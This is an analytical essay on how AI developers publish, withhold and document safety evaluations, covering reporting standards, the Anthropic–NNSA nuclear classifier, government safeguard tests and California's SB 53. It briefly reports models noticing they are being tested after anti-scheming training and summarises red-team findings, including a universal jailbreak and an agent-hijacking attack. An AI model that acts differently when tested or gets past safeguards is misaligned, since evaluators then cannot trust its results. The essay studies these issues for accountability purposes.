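Selection also happens earlier, when researchers choose a subject. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies and six American universities. It used an AI model to classify the papers from their titles and abstracts. The companies wrote mostly about training models to behave well and testing them before release, while work on bias came mainly from universities. Overall, safety made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

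Strauss and colleagues also searched the wider collection of generative AI papers for keywords about areas where AI in everyday use can do harm, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. The keywords appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. On these figures, universities hardly did better than the companies, which the researchers accuse of severe neglect. A keyword search of titles and abstracts would also miss some relevant papers, such as one that studies a chatbot's advice on drug doses without using any of the listed medical words.

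Only four papers in Strauss and colleagues' data deal with moderation and filtering. The data exclude system cards, where developers often report how well their safeguards work, so this count doesn't show how many tests of misuse filters became public.

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 documents that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, such as papers and leaderboards. The scores measured how much detail each source gave about seven social impacts, including bias, privacy and environmental harm. They ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context. The developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while evaluations by others averaged 2.64.

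That comparison probably makes the outsiders look better than they are. A developer's release document gets a zero for every impact it leaves out, but an outside paper rarely gets a zero because it was sampled through a search for that impact. Reuel and colleagues also excluded evaluations that METR, Apollo Research and the British institute carried out with developers, since those mostly concern other risks. Their results are about social impacts and may not apply to tests of misuse filters or monitoring.

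Changes within one company over time are better evidence because they compare the company with itself. Meta published detailed bias tests for its OPT model and the first two generations of Llama, but only vague remarks for its most recent release. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply across developers after the third quarter of 2023, even though companies had already shown they could produce the numbers.

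Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people involved in developing models. One said of bias, citing the political climate, that "it's something we downplay". The same person said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulation. Another said that companies leave out environmental results because they don't want to look bad. A third said that good methods for measuring most social impacts barely exist and take a long time to design. These are ten people's opinions, but they suggest that some tests are never run and that companies keep the results of others private.

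### Who has to approve a paper

Anthropic's written policy specifies who approves its risk reports. Leaks have exposed parts of Google's rules for research papers. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, a February 2021 Reuters story on ARY News, describes a "sensitive topics" review Google had introduced for studies of dozens of issues, including bias in its own services. Reviewers had demanded changes to at least three AI papers to keep the papers from casting Google's technology in a negative light.

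One of the three papers showed how to extract training data from language models. Its co-author Nicholas Carlini complained to colleagues that Google's lawyers had required the researchers to replace "dangers" with "risks" and to delete the finding that a model had leaked copyrighted content, along with references to Google technology. Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone and said they had corrected inaccurate legal terms. If Carlini's account is right, the published paper reported its findings selectively, and readers could not have noticed because a finished paper doesn't show what was deleted. Google promised to change its procedures and said that most papers would need no extra vetting.

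Four years later, Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a Financial Times report that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. The stated concern was competition. Even if such a rule didn't target safety results, it would delay any safety paper whose subject managers considered strategic, whether its findings were favourable or unfavourable.

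According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's. Accounts differ on what the work on Google's models found. ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란* describes a paper showing that Gemini performed worse than GPT-4. Sada El-Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية* says the paper found Gemini less capable and less safe.

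If the second version is correct, DeepMind withheld an unfavourable safety comparison. According to ZDNet Korea, the company replied that it publishes papers on security flaws after giving the affected company time to act, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers. This disclosure policy may explain a delay to the research on OpenAI's models, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind would hold back a comparison that made Gemini look bad.

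The allegations about OpenAI mostly concern its economic research rather than its safety evaluations. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes a WIRED article in which four unnamed people said that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish work on AI's possible harm to the economy. OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope. Gizmodo reports that Tom Cunningham, an economist who left, told colleagues that the team had more or less become the company's advocacy arm. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders repeats a claim from other unnamed sources that OpenAI's policy chief had stopped or sidelined several studies, including one on how ChatGPT influences career decisions. Even if true, these allegations don't show that OpenAI stopped or hid a safety test.

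Most of these accounts come from people who wouldn't give their names, and some staff have contractual reasons to keep quiet. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* described contracts at Google DeepMind in Britain that forbid staff from ever criticizing the company. Google told staff it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave, and it removed the restriction on former employees from new contracts but didn't change existing ones. British law already voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from disclosing, for example, a danger to health and safety, but one employee thought the clause would intimidate people anyway. This matters because an employee may be the only person who can tell the public that an unpublished test exists.

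### Reasons to hold back and reasons to publish

Financial incentives explain some of the pattern in the transparency index. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help a company sell its model, while published risks could expose it to lawsuits. Strauss and colleagues make a similar argument about the detailed records companies keep of their products in use, which might reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation. Publishing a failed safety test gives critics and competitors a result to quote, which a company can avoid by not running the test.

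Yet companies do publish unfavourable results. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that their anti-scheming training made models more often mention that they were being tested, a finding that weakened their own headline figure. The Future of Life Institute credits Alibaba with being more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. Strauss and colleagues note that Anthropic has described people using its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. OpenAI regularly publishes similar reports. Reports of misuse are probably easier to publish than failed tests, since they also show the company catching the culprits.

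Developers that sell to businesses can benefit from being open, because their customers take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. The three highest scorers in the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. Amazon does too, but it scored only 39. The large developers in the Frontier Model Forum all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a very high one.

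Public scoring can prompt companies to disclose more. An earlier study found that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they were keeping a promise to protect their models from theft. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed such measures, some for the first time in response to the index.

Strict publication rules may also lead staff to leave a company. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepMind began losing more talent to rivals around the time it tightened its rules. Researchers at Zeki, which supplied the data, think the rules may have made the company less attractive to people who want to publish. Competitors were recruiting hard in the same period, so the timing alone doesn't prove that the rules were the cause.

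### Why the unpublished share is unknown

The share of tests that a developer leaves unpublished is

1 − (tests published / tests begun).

Outsiders can try to count the published tests, but usually only the company knows how many it began, and that number can completely change what a result means. Suppose a developer publishes three favourable tests of a filter, and each test had a 5% chance of favouring a useless filter. If the developer began only three tests, the evidence is very strong, because a useless filter would pass all three only once in 8,000 times (0.05³). If it began 60, a useless filter would produce at least three favourable results about 58% of the time. The three published reports could be identical in both cases, even though 95% of the tests went unpublished in the second.

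When dozens of studies measure the same effect, statisticians can sometimes detect that some are missing, for instance if small studies with disappointing results are suspiciously rare. This method is of little use when only a handful of tests of one intervention on one model are public. Leaks don't solve the problem either. If the accounts of DeepMind's rules are accurate, they show that at least two papers stayed inside the company for a time, but not out of how many.

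The absence of a published result is also weak evidence that anyone suppressed it. The developer may not have run the test, may still be analysing the results or may have published them somewhere unexpected. Even a careful search can miss disclosures. Wan and colleagues had both their own team and an AI agent search for the same disclosures at six companies. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had overlooked on 13 of 100 criteria per company, and missed information that the team had found on 8. When all 13 companies saw their provisional scores, their corrections and new disclosures raised the average score by nearly 10 points.

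Developers may decline to take part for mundane reasons. Seven of those that Wan and colleagues approached declined, and one company explained that its team was too busy to prepare a report. A public register that listed each test before it began would show how many tests are started, including those never published, if developers used it consistently.

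## How much of a published report a reader can check

A developer can publish a test and still leave out what a reader needs to judge it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what the developer is claiming, what the test measured, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Readers without access to the model or the test have to answer these questions from the published report.

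### What the document has to contain

The Canadian government's guidance *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED Canada) lists five things that every report should state. One is the test's purpose, including what kind of user it simulates, such as an ordinary user who asks once or someone who rephrases the same question hundreds of times.

The report should also explain the method, including the requests, the measure and the grading. If a language model graded the answers, the report should, according to the guidance, include that model's version and instructions, and how extensively people checked its grades. Without the grading rule, a reader can't tell whether a "harmful answer" was a full recipe or a vague hint.

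The remaining items are the exact model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. In the guidance's example of uncertainty, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly isn't clearly better.

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, consider a developer that says RLHF, a form of training based on people's ratings of answers, cut toxic outputs by 80% compared with the base model. They would want to see the base checkpoint, the test code and procedure, the training configuration, and the reward model that scored answers during training. They report that developers almost never release the reward model or the test procedure. The missing test procedure is the bigger problem for a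 reader who only wants to check the 80% figure, because that check requires the two models and the test. The reward model matters mainly for repeating the training.

Even published details can be hard to find. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found 947 different section names, and information about how to use a model appeared under 97 labels.

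### The STREAM standard

A common format would help with both problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It grew out of a checklist for judging such reports, written by co-author Luca Righetti. The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately, merged their drafts, and revised the result after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They chose this subject partly because experts seem to agree more about which capabilities are dangerous in chemistry and biology than in many other areas.

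STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. Most of them would also be useful for a test of an intervention, though some need changes.

| Group (criteria) | What the report has to state | In a test of an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The threat, what a score would prove, a sample question and answer | Same, with a sample attack |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number and type of questions, who or what graded them, how well graders agreed | Same |
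| Model elicitation (3) | Model version, active safeguards, efforts to get the model's best performance | Same for both versions, plus the effort spent on getting past the safeguard |
| Model performance (3) | Scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions | Results with and without the intervention are essential |
| Baseline performance (5) | Human scores, or another comparison | The main comparison is the model without the intervention |
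| Interpretation (5) | Conclusions, what would have changed them, disagreements, time to consider the results, forecasts | Mostly the same |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and further requirements for a full point. For example, a report that uses an automated grader must at least state whether anyone checked it against human graders or another automated one. The full point also requires stating how well the graders agreed and whether the check covered all the answers or only some. In McCaslin and colleagues' model answer, three experts regraded a random 192 of 1,920 responses, and their grades correlated at about 0.8 with the automated ones.

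McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion, although some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for human expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. Developers can leave out sensitive details without losing points if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include its statement about them, but the reader then has to trust that body.

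STREAM uses "baseline" to mean a comparison such as a human score, so a developer could do well on the baseline criteria without ever testing the model with the intervention removed. The standard recommends testing with and without safeguards, and one criterion covers results under different conditions, but a developer can earn the full point for it by explaining why it ran no such tests. That may be reasonable for a report on what a model can do, but it means a report claiming that a filter works could get a perfect score without any evidence that it does. STREAM also has no criterion for reporting how many harmless requests the safeguards refuse, or how many tests the developer began and didn't publish.

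A report should also carefully describe the version without the intervention. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 system card, the model with safeguards scored higher than the one without. They suggest that training a model to answer everything may damage its abilities. If so, a developer that uses such a model as the baseline could underestimate the effect of its safeguards, because the damaged model would give less useful answers to dangerous questions than an undamaged one.

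### Three model reports compared with STREAM

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators then applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in their tally, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven.

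Those totals combine the best parts of all three documents, and every individual test fell well short of them. OpenAI's report at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for a single test was 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind. The companies also had different strengths. For a virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but left out confidence intervals.

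The researchers single out three weaknesses that all the reports shared. None gave a sample question, fully described how the testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or specified which results would have changed the conclusion. All three matter for interventions too. If a report on a filter test doesn't fully describe the attacks, for instance, readers don't know how hard the attackers tried.

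Leaving out a sample question is most serious when the test is private. Anthropic's report described a 33-question test of knowledge about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple facts or detailed planning. The researchers recommend publishing one question with the dangerous details blacked out.

For its o3 report, OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model had to pick one correct answer, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version it recommends, in which the model has to find all the correct answers. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, when the easier version may have been unable to show the difference. The same could happen with a filter test that used only easy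 attacks, since a weak filter and a strong one might both stop them all.

The scoring required judgement. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately and then settled disagreements with the third. They sent the results to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, so a check by people who hadn't would be useful. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of spring 2025 and were published before STREAM existed, so the results don't show whether developers have followed it since. The researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed over time.

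### Two audits of what developers claim

STREAM looks at one kind of test in depth. Two audits on the website of ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, examined individual claims from many documents. One of them, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, used a six-field rubric to assess whether a reader could validate each claim using only the information released with it. It covered 61 claims in 16 public documents from 12 developers and found that 13 of them (21%) were directly verifiable.

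The abstract doesn't list the six fields, but the most common failures suggest what they cover. These failures are ambiguous wording, an incomplete description of the test procedure, and no access to the context of the evaluation. A developer could fix ambiguous wording by rewriting a sentence and an incomplete description by adding a few paragraphs, but providing access to the context may require sharing data or a model.

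In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, alignment and evaluation from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs the same benchmarks on many models. The ratings used a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. Overall, 38.1% of claims were well supported, 20.1% were unsubstantiated and 41.8% fell in between. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

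The two headline figures don't show that the documents in Mahule's sample were nearly twice as easy to check as those in Chaudhury's, because a claim can have some support without being verifiable. For example, a model card might report that a model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a public test and include a table of results. One auditor might reasonably call the claim well supported because of the table, while another might call it unverifiable because the card doesn't give the grading instructions.

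The results also depend on the number of grades. If Mahule had used only two, "unsubstantiated" and "at least partly supported", the same ratings would have put 79.9% of the claims in the better group. The samples also differ greatly. Anyone can upload a model card to Hugging Face, whereas Chaudhury focused mainly on frontier AI companies. HELM's reports come from people who test other organisations' models, so they may be better documented than a developer's own claims.

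Both figures are less certain than they look. Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept, and even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 33%. Mahule's interval of 33.5% to 42.8% is almost exactly what 412 independent claims would produce, but the claims came from only 92 documents. A writer who supports one claim carefully probably supports the others too, so the interval should be wider.

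The conference listings don't indicate whether the two audits are main-conference or workshop papers, and workshop papers usually get a lighter review. The audits are therefore early evidence that poor documentation is common, but they don't reliably measure how common it is. Neither audit shows that the poorly documented claims are false, and neither abstract includes a separate figure for claims about interventions.

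### Who ran the test, and whether anyone repeated it

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose that reports include who the evaluators were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone independent reviewed their work. For a test of a filter, the details about access would show whether the evaluators could switch the filter off and how long they had to attack it.

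Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading models for each kind of information, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.86. Reports scored fairly well on stating their limitations (1.30) but badly on access (0.35) and worst on integrity (0.15), which covers how the developer selected and paid the evaluators. Seven of the 20 came from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes), and all seven got zero for integrity, the information that bears most directly on their independence. As with STREAM, the scores measure openness rather than quality, so a report would get full marks for review if it stated that nobody had reviewed the work and justified this.

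For *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built software that gathers published results automatically, so developers don't have to fill in another form. It traces each score to the exact test and scoring rule behind it. For example, GPT-5's 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on one version of the test, MATH-500. The software also shows whether the developer or someone else reported each score, and flags missing settings, missing documentation and disagreements between sources.

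Ghosh and colleagues applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. They found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the score. Half the benchmarks had 10.7% or less of the documentation needed to complete the cards. Some of these gaps may come from the databases the software reads, which could lack a setting that a developer published in a PDF.

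Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, so readers could rarely compare a score with a second report. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases, though the benchmarks that attract several reports may be unusual. These counts cover benchmark scores in general, so they don't show how often anyone repeats a test of an intervention.

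### One claim reported badly and well

The invented filter test from the start can show what better reporting would change. The model answered 60 of 200 dangerous requests without the filter and 12 with it. A developer might report this as follows:

> Our new filter blocks 80% of dangerous requests, so the model is safe to release.

The number is correct in one sense, because harmful answers fell by 80%. But the filter made a difference to only 48 of the 200 requests, or 24%, and the model with the filter on declined 188 of them, or 94%. A reader who sees only the sentence can't tell which of these the developer means. Nor does it say who attacked the filter, how the developer graded the answers, or whether customers get the same filter. A better report might read:

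> We tested version 3 of the filter on the released model, with the settings that customers get. Two chemists spent 40 hours writing 200 requests for help with toxic chemicals, none of which we had used to train the filter. They tried each request once, and we did not test repeated attempts. The model gave 60 harmful answers without the filter and 12 with it, a fall of 24 percentage points (95% interval: 18 to 30). An automated grader marked all 400 responses. Two other chemists, who did not know whether the filter was on, regraded a random 80 and disagreed with the grader on 4. On 500 harmless chemistry questions, refusals rose from 5 to 20. Before the test, we told a government institute that more than 20 harmful answers with the filter on would delay the release. In our only earlier test of the filter, with 100 requests, harmful answers fell from 28 to 9.

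The second version is much longer than the first but still only a paragraph. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own examples, they also found that a few sentences were enough to meet many of their criteria.

Critics can also use the published details to question the result. The chemists disagreed with the grader on 5% of the responses they checked, which suggests about 20 errors among all 400. In the worst case, all 20 would be harmful answers that the grader missed with the filter on. The model would then have given 32 harmful answers with the filter on, and the filter's effect would be 14 percentage points instead of 24. A reader might also ask why the developer set its limit at 20 harmful answers.

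Even this report would fail STREAM's strict pass mark. For example, it doesn't include a sample request and answer or name the grading model.

### When a complete report is false

A developer could fill in every item and still mislead its readers. McCaslin and colleagues accept this, saying that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are highly flawed, as long as it gives outsiders enough information to notice the flaws. Readers can notice flaws that the developer describes honestly, such as the single attempt per request in the invented report, but they couldn't tell if the developer had secretly used a stricter filter for the test than its customers get, because the report would look the same.

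Cases from other industries make this worry plausible. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which deliberately manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars. Reporting the measured emissions on a form would not have exposed this, because the cars behaved differently during the test. They also mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years. A reporting standard might have helped more in that case if it had required the company to list all its relevant data.

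Detailed reporting still makes lying riskier. An employee or an outside evaluator who has seen the records could refute "12 harmful answers out of 200, with the settings that customers get", whereas "our filter is highly effective" is too vague to refute easily. A developer that has to state how many tests it ran can hide a test with a bad result only by giving a false number, which someone else may be able to disprove. This protection is weak if no outsider sees the records, and a reporting standard can't by itself give outsiders access to them.

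A standard also won't catch some omissions. Some of STREAM's items apply only in certain circumstances, such as when a developer has changed a benchmark's recommended method, and McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often can't tell whether a developer has wrongly skipped one. ISED Canada warns that very rigid rules could encourage gaming. Someone also has to make developers comply. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), which is about training data disclosure, describes a gap between what rules require and what anyone enforces, and another between publishing information and changing what developers do.

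Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, a major AI conference, require researchers to list every claim their paper makes about the safety of a frontier model, along with the evidence needed to check it. If they couldn't show reviewers that evidence, even in confidence, they could still mention the result as background, but they couldn't use it to argue that a safeguard is adequate or that a model is safe to release. The proposal covers only conference papers, so a developer could still make the same argument in a system card.

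## What is withheld, and on whose authority

Some gaps in published reports are oversights and others are deliberate. A developer may leave out a sample test question because it didn't think to include one, or because a real question about growing a dangerous virus could teach a reader something about how to do it. To judge the omission, it helps to know who decided on it, what harm they wanted to prevent, and whether anyone outside the company has seen the missing material.

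### Five grounds for withholding

The developer in the invented filter test could have several reasons for keeping parts of it private.

The method for training the filter might be a trade secret. Readers can still judge the test result, but without the method, another laboratory can't build the same filter to check whether it works as well as reported.

The requests and answers might help someone do harm, especially those that got past the filter. If the developer withholds them, readers can't tell whether the attacks were realistic or whether the grader was right to call an answer harmful.

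Publishing other details, such as how the developer stores the model or which accounts it watches, could put the developer's own systems at risk. When these details are withheld, readers lose evidence about whether the filter would protect anyone in practice, because someone who steals a copy of the model can run it without the filter.

A contract with an outside evaluator, supplier or customer may also require confidentiality, even for information that is neither dangerous nor commercially valuable. Readers may therefore miss a critical finding only because the developer didn't approve its publication, and they may not even learn that the test took place.

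Finally, a government can classify information, restricting access to it by law because its release could damage national security. Readers cannot see the material, and often cannot see the explanation of why it is dangerous, which may be classified too.

| Ground | Who decides | Who may see the material | Can anyone appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The developer | Its staff and outsiders it chooses | A court can order disclosure in a lawsuit, often only to the other side |
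| Detail that would help misuse | The developer, or the evaluator who found it | Invited evaluators and government testers | Readers have no formal route |
| Security of the developer's systems | The developer | Some staff, sometimes government testers | Readers have no formal route |
| Contract | The parties, though the developer often sets the terms | The parties | The parties can renegotiate, and the law protects some reports to authorities |
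| Classification | A government agency | People with a security clearance who need it for their work | In the US, anyone can request the records and sue over a refusal, but courts usually defer to the agency |

The strictest ground for withholding information is the one that gives an ordinary American reader a formal right to object, though objections will rarely succeed. On most other grounds, the reader can only ask the company for the information.

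The grounds for withholding information can also overlap. Suppose an attack gets past a developer's filter nine times out of ten. Publishing the attack would help criminals, and its success rate would embarrass the developer. If the developer blacks out the whole paragraph containing both and cites public safety, readers can't tell which concern mattered more.

### The filter for nuclear-weapons questions

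Nuclear weapons are the hardest case, because the government keeps much of what makes a question dangerous secret. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the US nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the agency worked in a top secret environment and looked for ways people could misuse the model, such as to develop weapons. The agency later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

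The two organisations then built a classifier together. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it was 96% accurate in testing. Anthropic says the NNSA supplied a list of risk indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with the company. Anthropic turned the list into the classifier and tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts, which it generated from NNSA examples.

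FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts. Anthropic ran them through the filter, and the NNSA checked its scores against the expected labels. They then adjusted the filter and repeated the process. In the published test, the filter caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

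Anthropic doesn't state how many of the prompts were harmless, but its percentages are enough to estimate it. Every error was a missed dangerous prompt, and the filter missed 5.2% of those. Errors made up 3.8% of all labels. If d is the share of prompts that were dangerous, then

0.052 × d = 0.038, so d ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were therefore dangerous. A test with 85 harmless prompts and 231 dangerous ones, 12 of which the filter missed, would fit all three percentages and FedScoop's total. Other counts would fit too, but they would have to be similar unless the test had many more than 300 prompts.

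With those counts, the 95% interval for the share of dangerous prompts missed is about 3% to 9%. The test produced no false alarms on 85 harmless prompts, which by the 3/n rule excludes only false-alarm rates above about 3.5%. If the true rate were 1%, a test of this size would still show no false alarms 43% of the time.

A 1% false-alarm rate could matter a great deal in real use, because nearly everyone who asks about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose there are 100,000 harmless conversations about it and 10 dangerous ones. The filter would flag 1,000 of the harmless conversations and nine or ten of the dangerous ones, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

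Anthropic's filter wrongly flagged conversations about nuclear weapons after events in the Middle East brought them into the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. Members of Anthropic's own red team, who didn't know that the filter was running, also sent deliberately worrying prompts during routine tests, and the filter caught them. The company concludes that the filter works well on real conversations, but it doesn't disclose the detection rate, the false-alarm rate or the number of flagged conversations.

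The published figures show how well the filter sorts prompts but not how much harm it prevents, because Anthropic gives no baseline for how often Claude answered the dangerous prompts without the filter. The company also doesn't say whether the final figures came from prompts it hadn't already used to improve the filter.

Neither partner had all the evidence:

| Evidence | NNSA | Anthropic | Public |
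|---|---|---|---|
| Classified knowledge behind the risk indicators | Yes | No | No |
| The risk indicators | Yes | Yes | No |
| Artificial test prompts and labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| Real conversations with Claude | No, to protect users' data | Yes | No |
| Overall results on the artificial prompts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic had users' conversations but lacked some of the knowledge needed to judge whether they were dangerous. The NNSA had that knowledge but didn't receive the conversations. Artificial prompts let the two work together without Anthropic revealing the conversations or the NNSA revealing what it knew. Anthropic concedes that real conversations often fall into grey areas that artificial ones don't capture well. The published test therefore can't settle how the filter performs on those real conversations, and neither organisation had everything needed to find out.

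### What government institutes publish

Government testers can see far more of a safeguard than customers can. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the company began giving the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) access in May 2025 to test its safeguards against biological misuse. The institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off account bans and some individual protections so that the testers could look for weaknesses in each part.

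The institute searched for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on a wide range of forbidden requests. Its findings filled more than a dozen detailed reports, and OpenAI fixed software, retrained some classifiers and tested its monitors against the new attacks. OpenAI says the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. By then, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms, which would probably get a real attacker banned.

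That is encouraging, but readers learn only the direction of the change, not its size. With such access, the institute could have measured how many hours an expert needed to break the safeguards in May and how many in August. OpenAI's post doesn't give either number.

The same post is much more specific about a test by the American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. When it combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI itself, about half of its attempts to take over the computer the agent was using succeeded. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, which presumably made it easier to publish the success rate.

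In both cases the public account came from the company under test. On its website, UK AISI referred readers to posts by OpenAI and Anthropic for the details, and NIST, which houses CAISI, did the same. This fits the original arrangement. When the American institute signed its agreements with the two companies, NIST said it would give them feedback on possible safety improvements. OpenAI would risk public contradiction if it misrepresented a government partner, but OpenAI still chose which parts of the institute's work to describe.

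The limits of this arrangement became clear in April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI considered it the best model in the world at individual cyber tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from ordinary users.

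UK AISI tested those safeguards too, and its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had addressed the problem, and that the launch version blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak in its own external red-teaming campaigns. But the institute could not run proper tests to verify the final version. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should have the final say on such a release.

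Hashim is right about the gap in the evidence. The institute's finding applied to an earlier configuration, and OpenAI's applied to the one that customers received. Neither finding shows that the fix would withstand another six hours of work by the same experts. It might, and OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring users and banning accounts. Repeating the government test on the final version would have been the obvious way to find out whether the fix held.

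The public knew that the institute had not completed its final check of the fix only because someone disclosed it. If the report had mentioned the jailbreak and the fix but not the unfinished check, most readers would have assumed that the institute had confirmed the fix. Disclosing that a test was not completed gives an attacker no useful information.

These arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI has since argued that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems through a stronger CAISI, because no state can fully match its expertise, resources and access. That could give the government better evidence about safeguards, but how much the public would learn depends on whether CAISI could publish its results without the developer's approval.

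### What the law requires developers to publish

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the most detailed state law on this subject. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part.

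The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few routes such as weapons of mass destruction or loss of control over a model. A developer can therefore comply without publishing anything about a filter against fraud or harassment. For covered risks, the developer must summarise its assessments but doesn't have to report results with and without a safeguard.

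Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original text for five years. They can't redact a required passage merely because they promised an evaluator or supplier to keep the matter private.

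A developer that only has to publish a summary can often leave something out without redacting it. If it runs ten tests of a filter and its summary omits the two with the worst results, the duty to explain redactions probably doesn't apply. SB 53 does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. If the omission made the summary misleading, the developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million. But only the state's attorney general can bring the case, and would first have to learn about the omitted tests.

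An employee could supply that information. SB 53 bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. It protects employees responsible for assessing and managing critical safety incidents, while others have to rely on California's general whistleblower protections. The new protection doesn't mention outside evaluators, whose contracts may be stricter.

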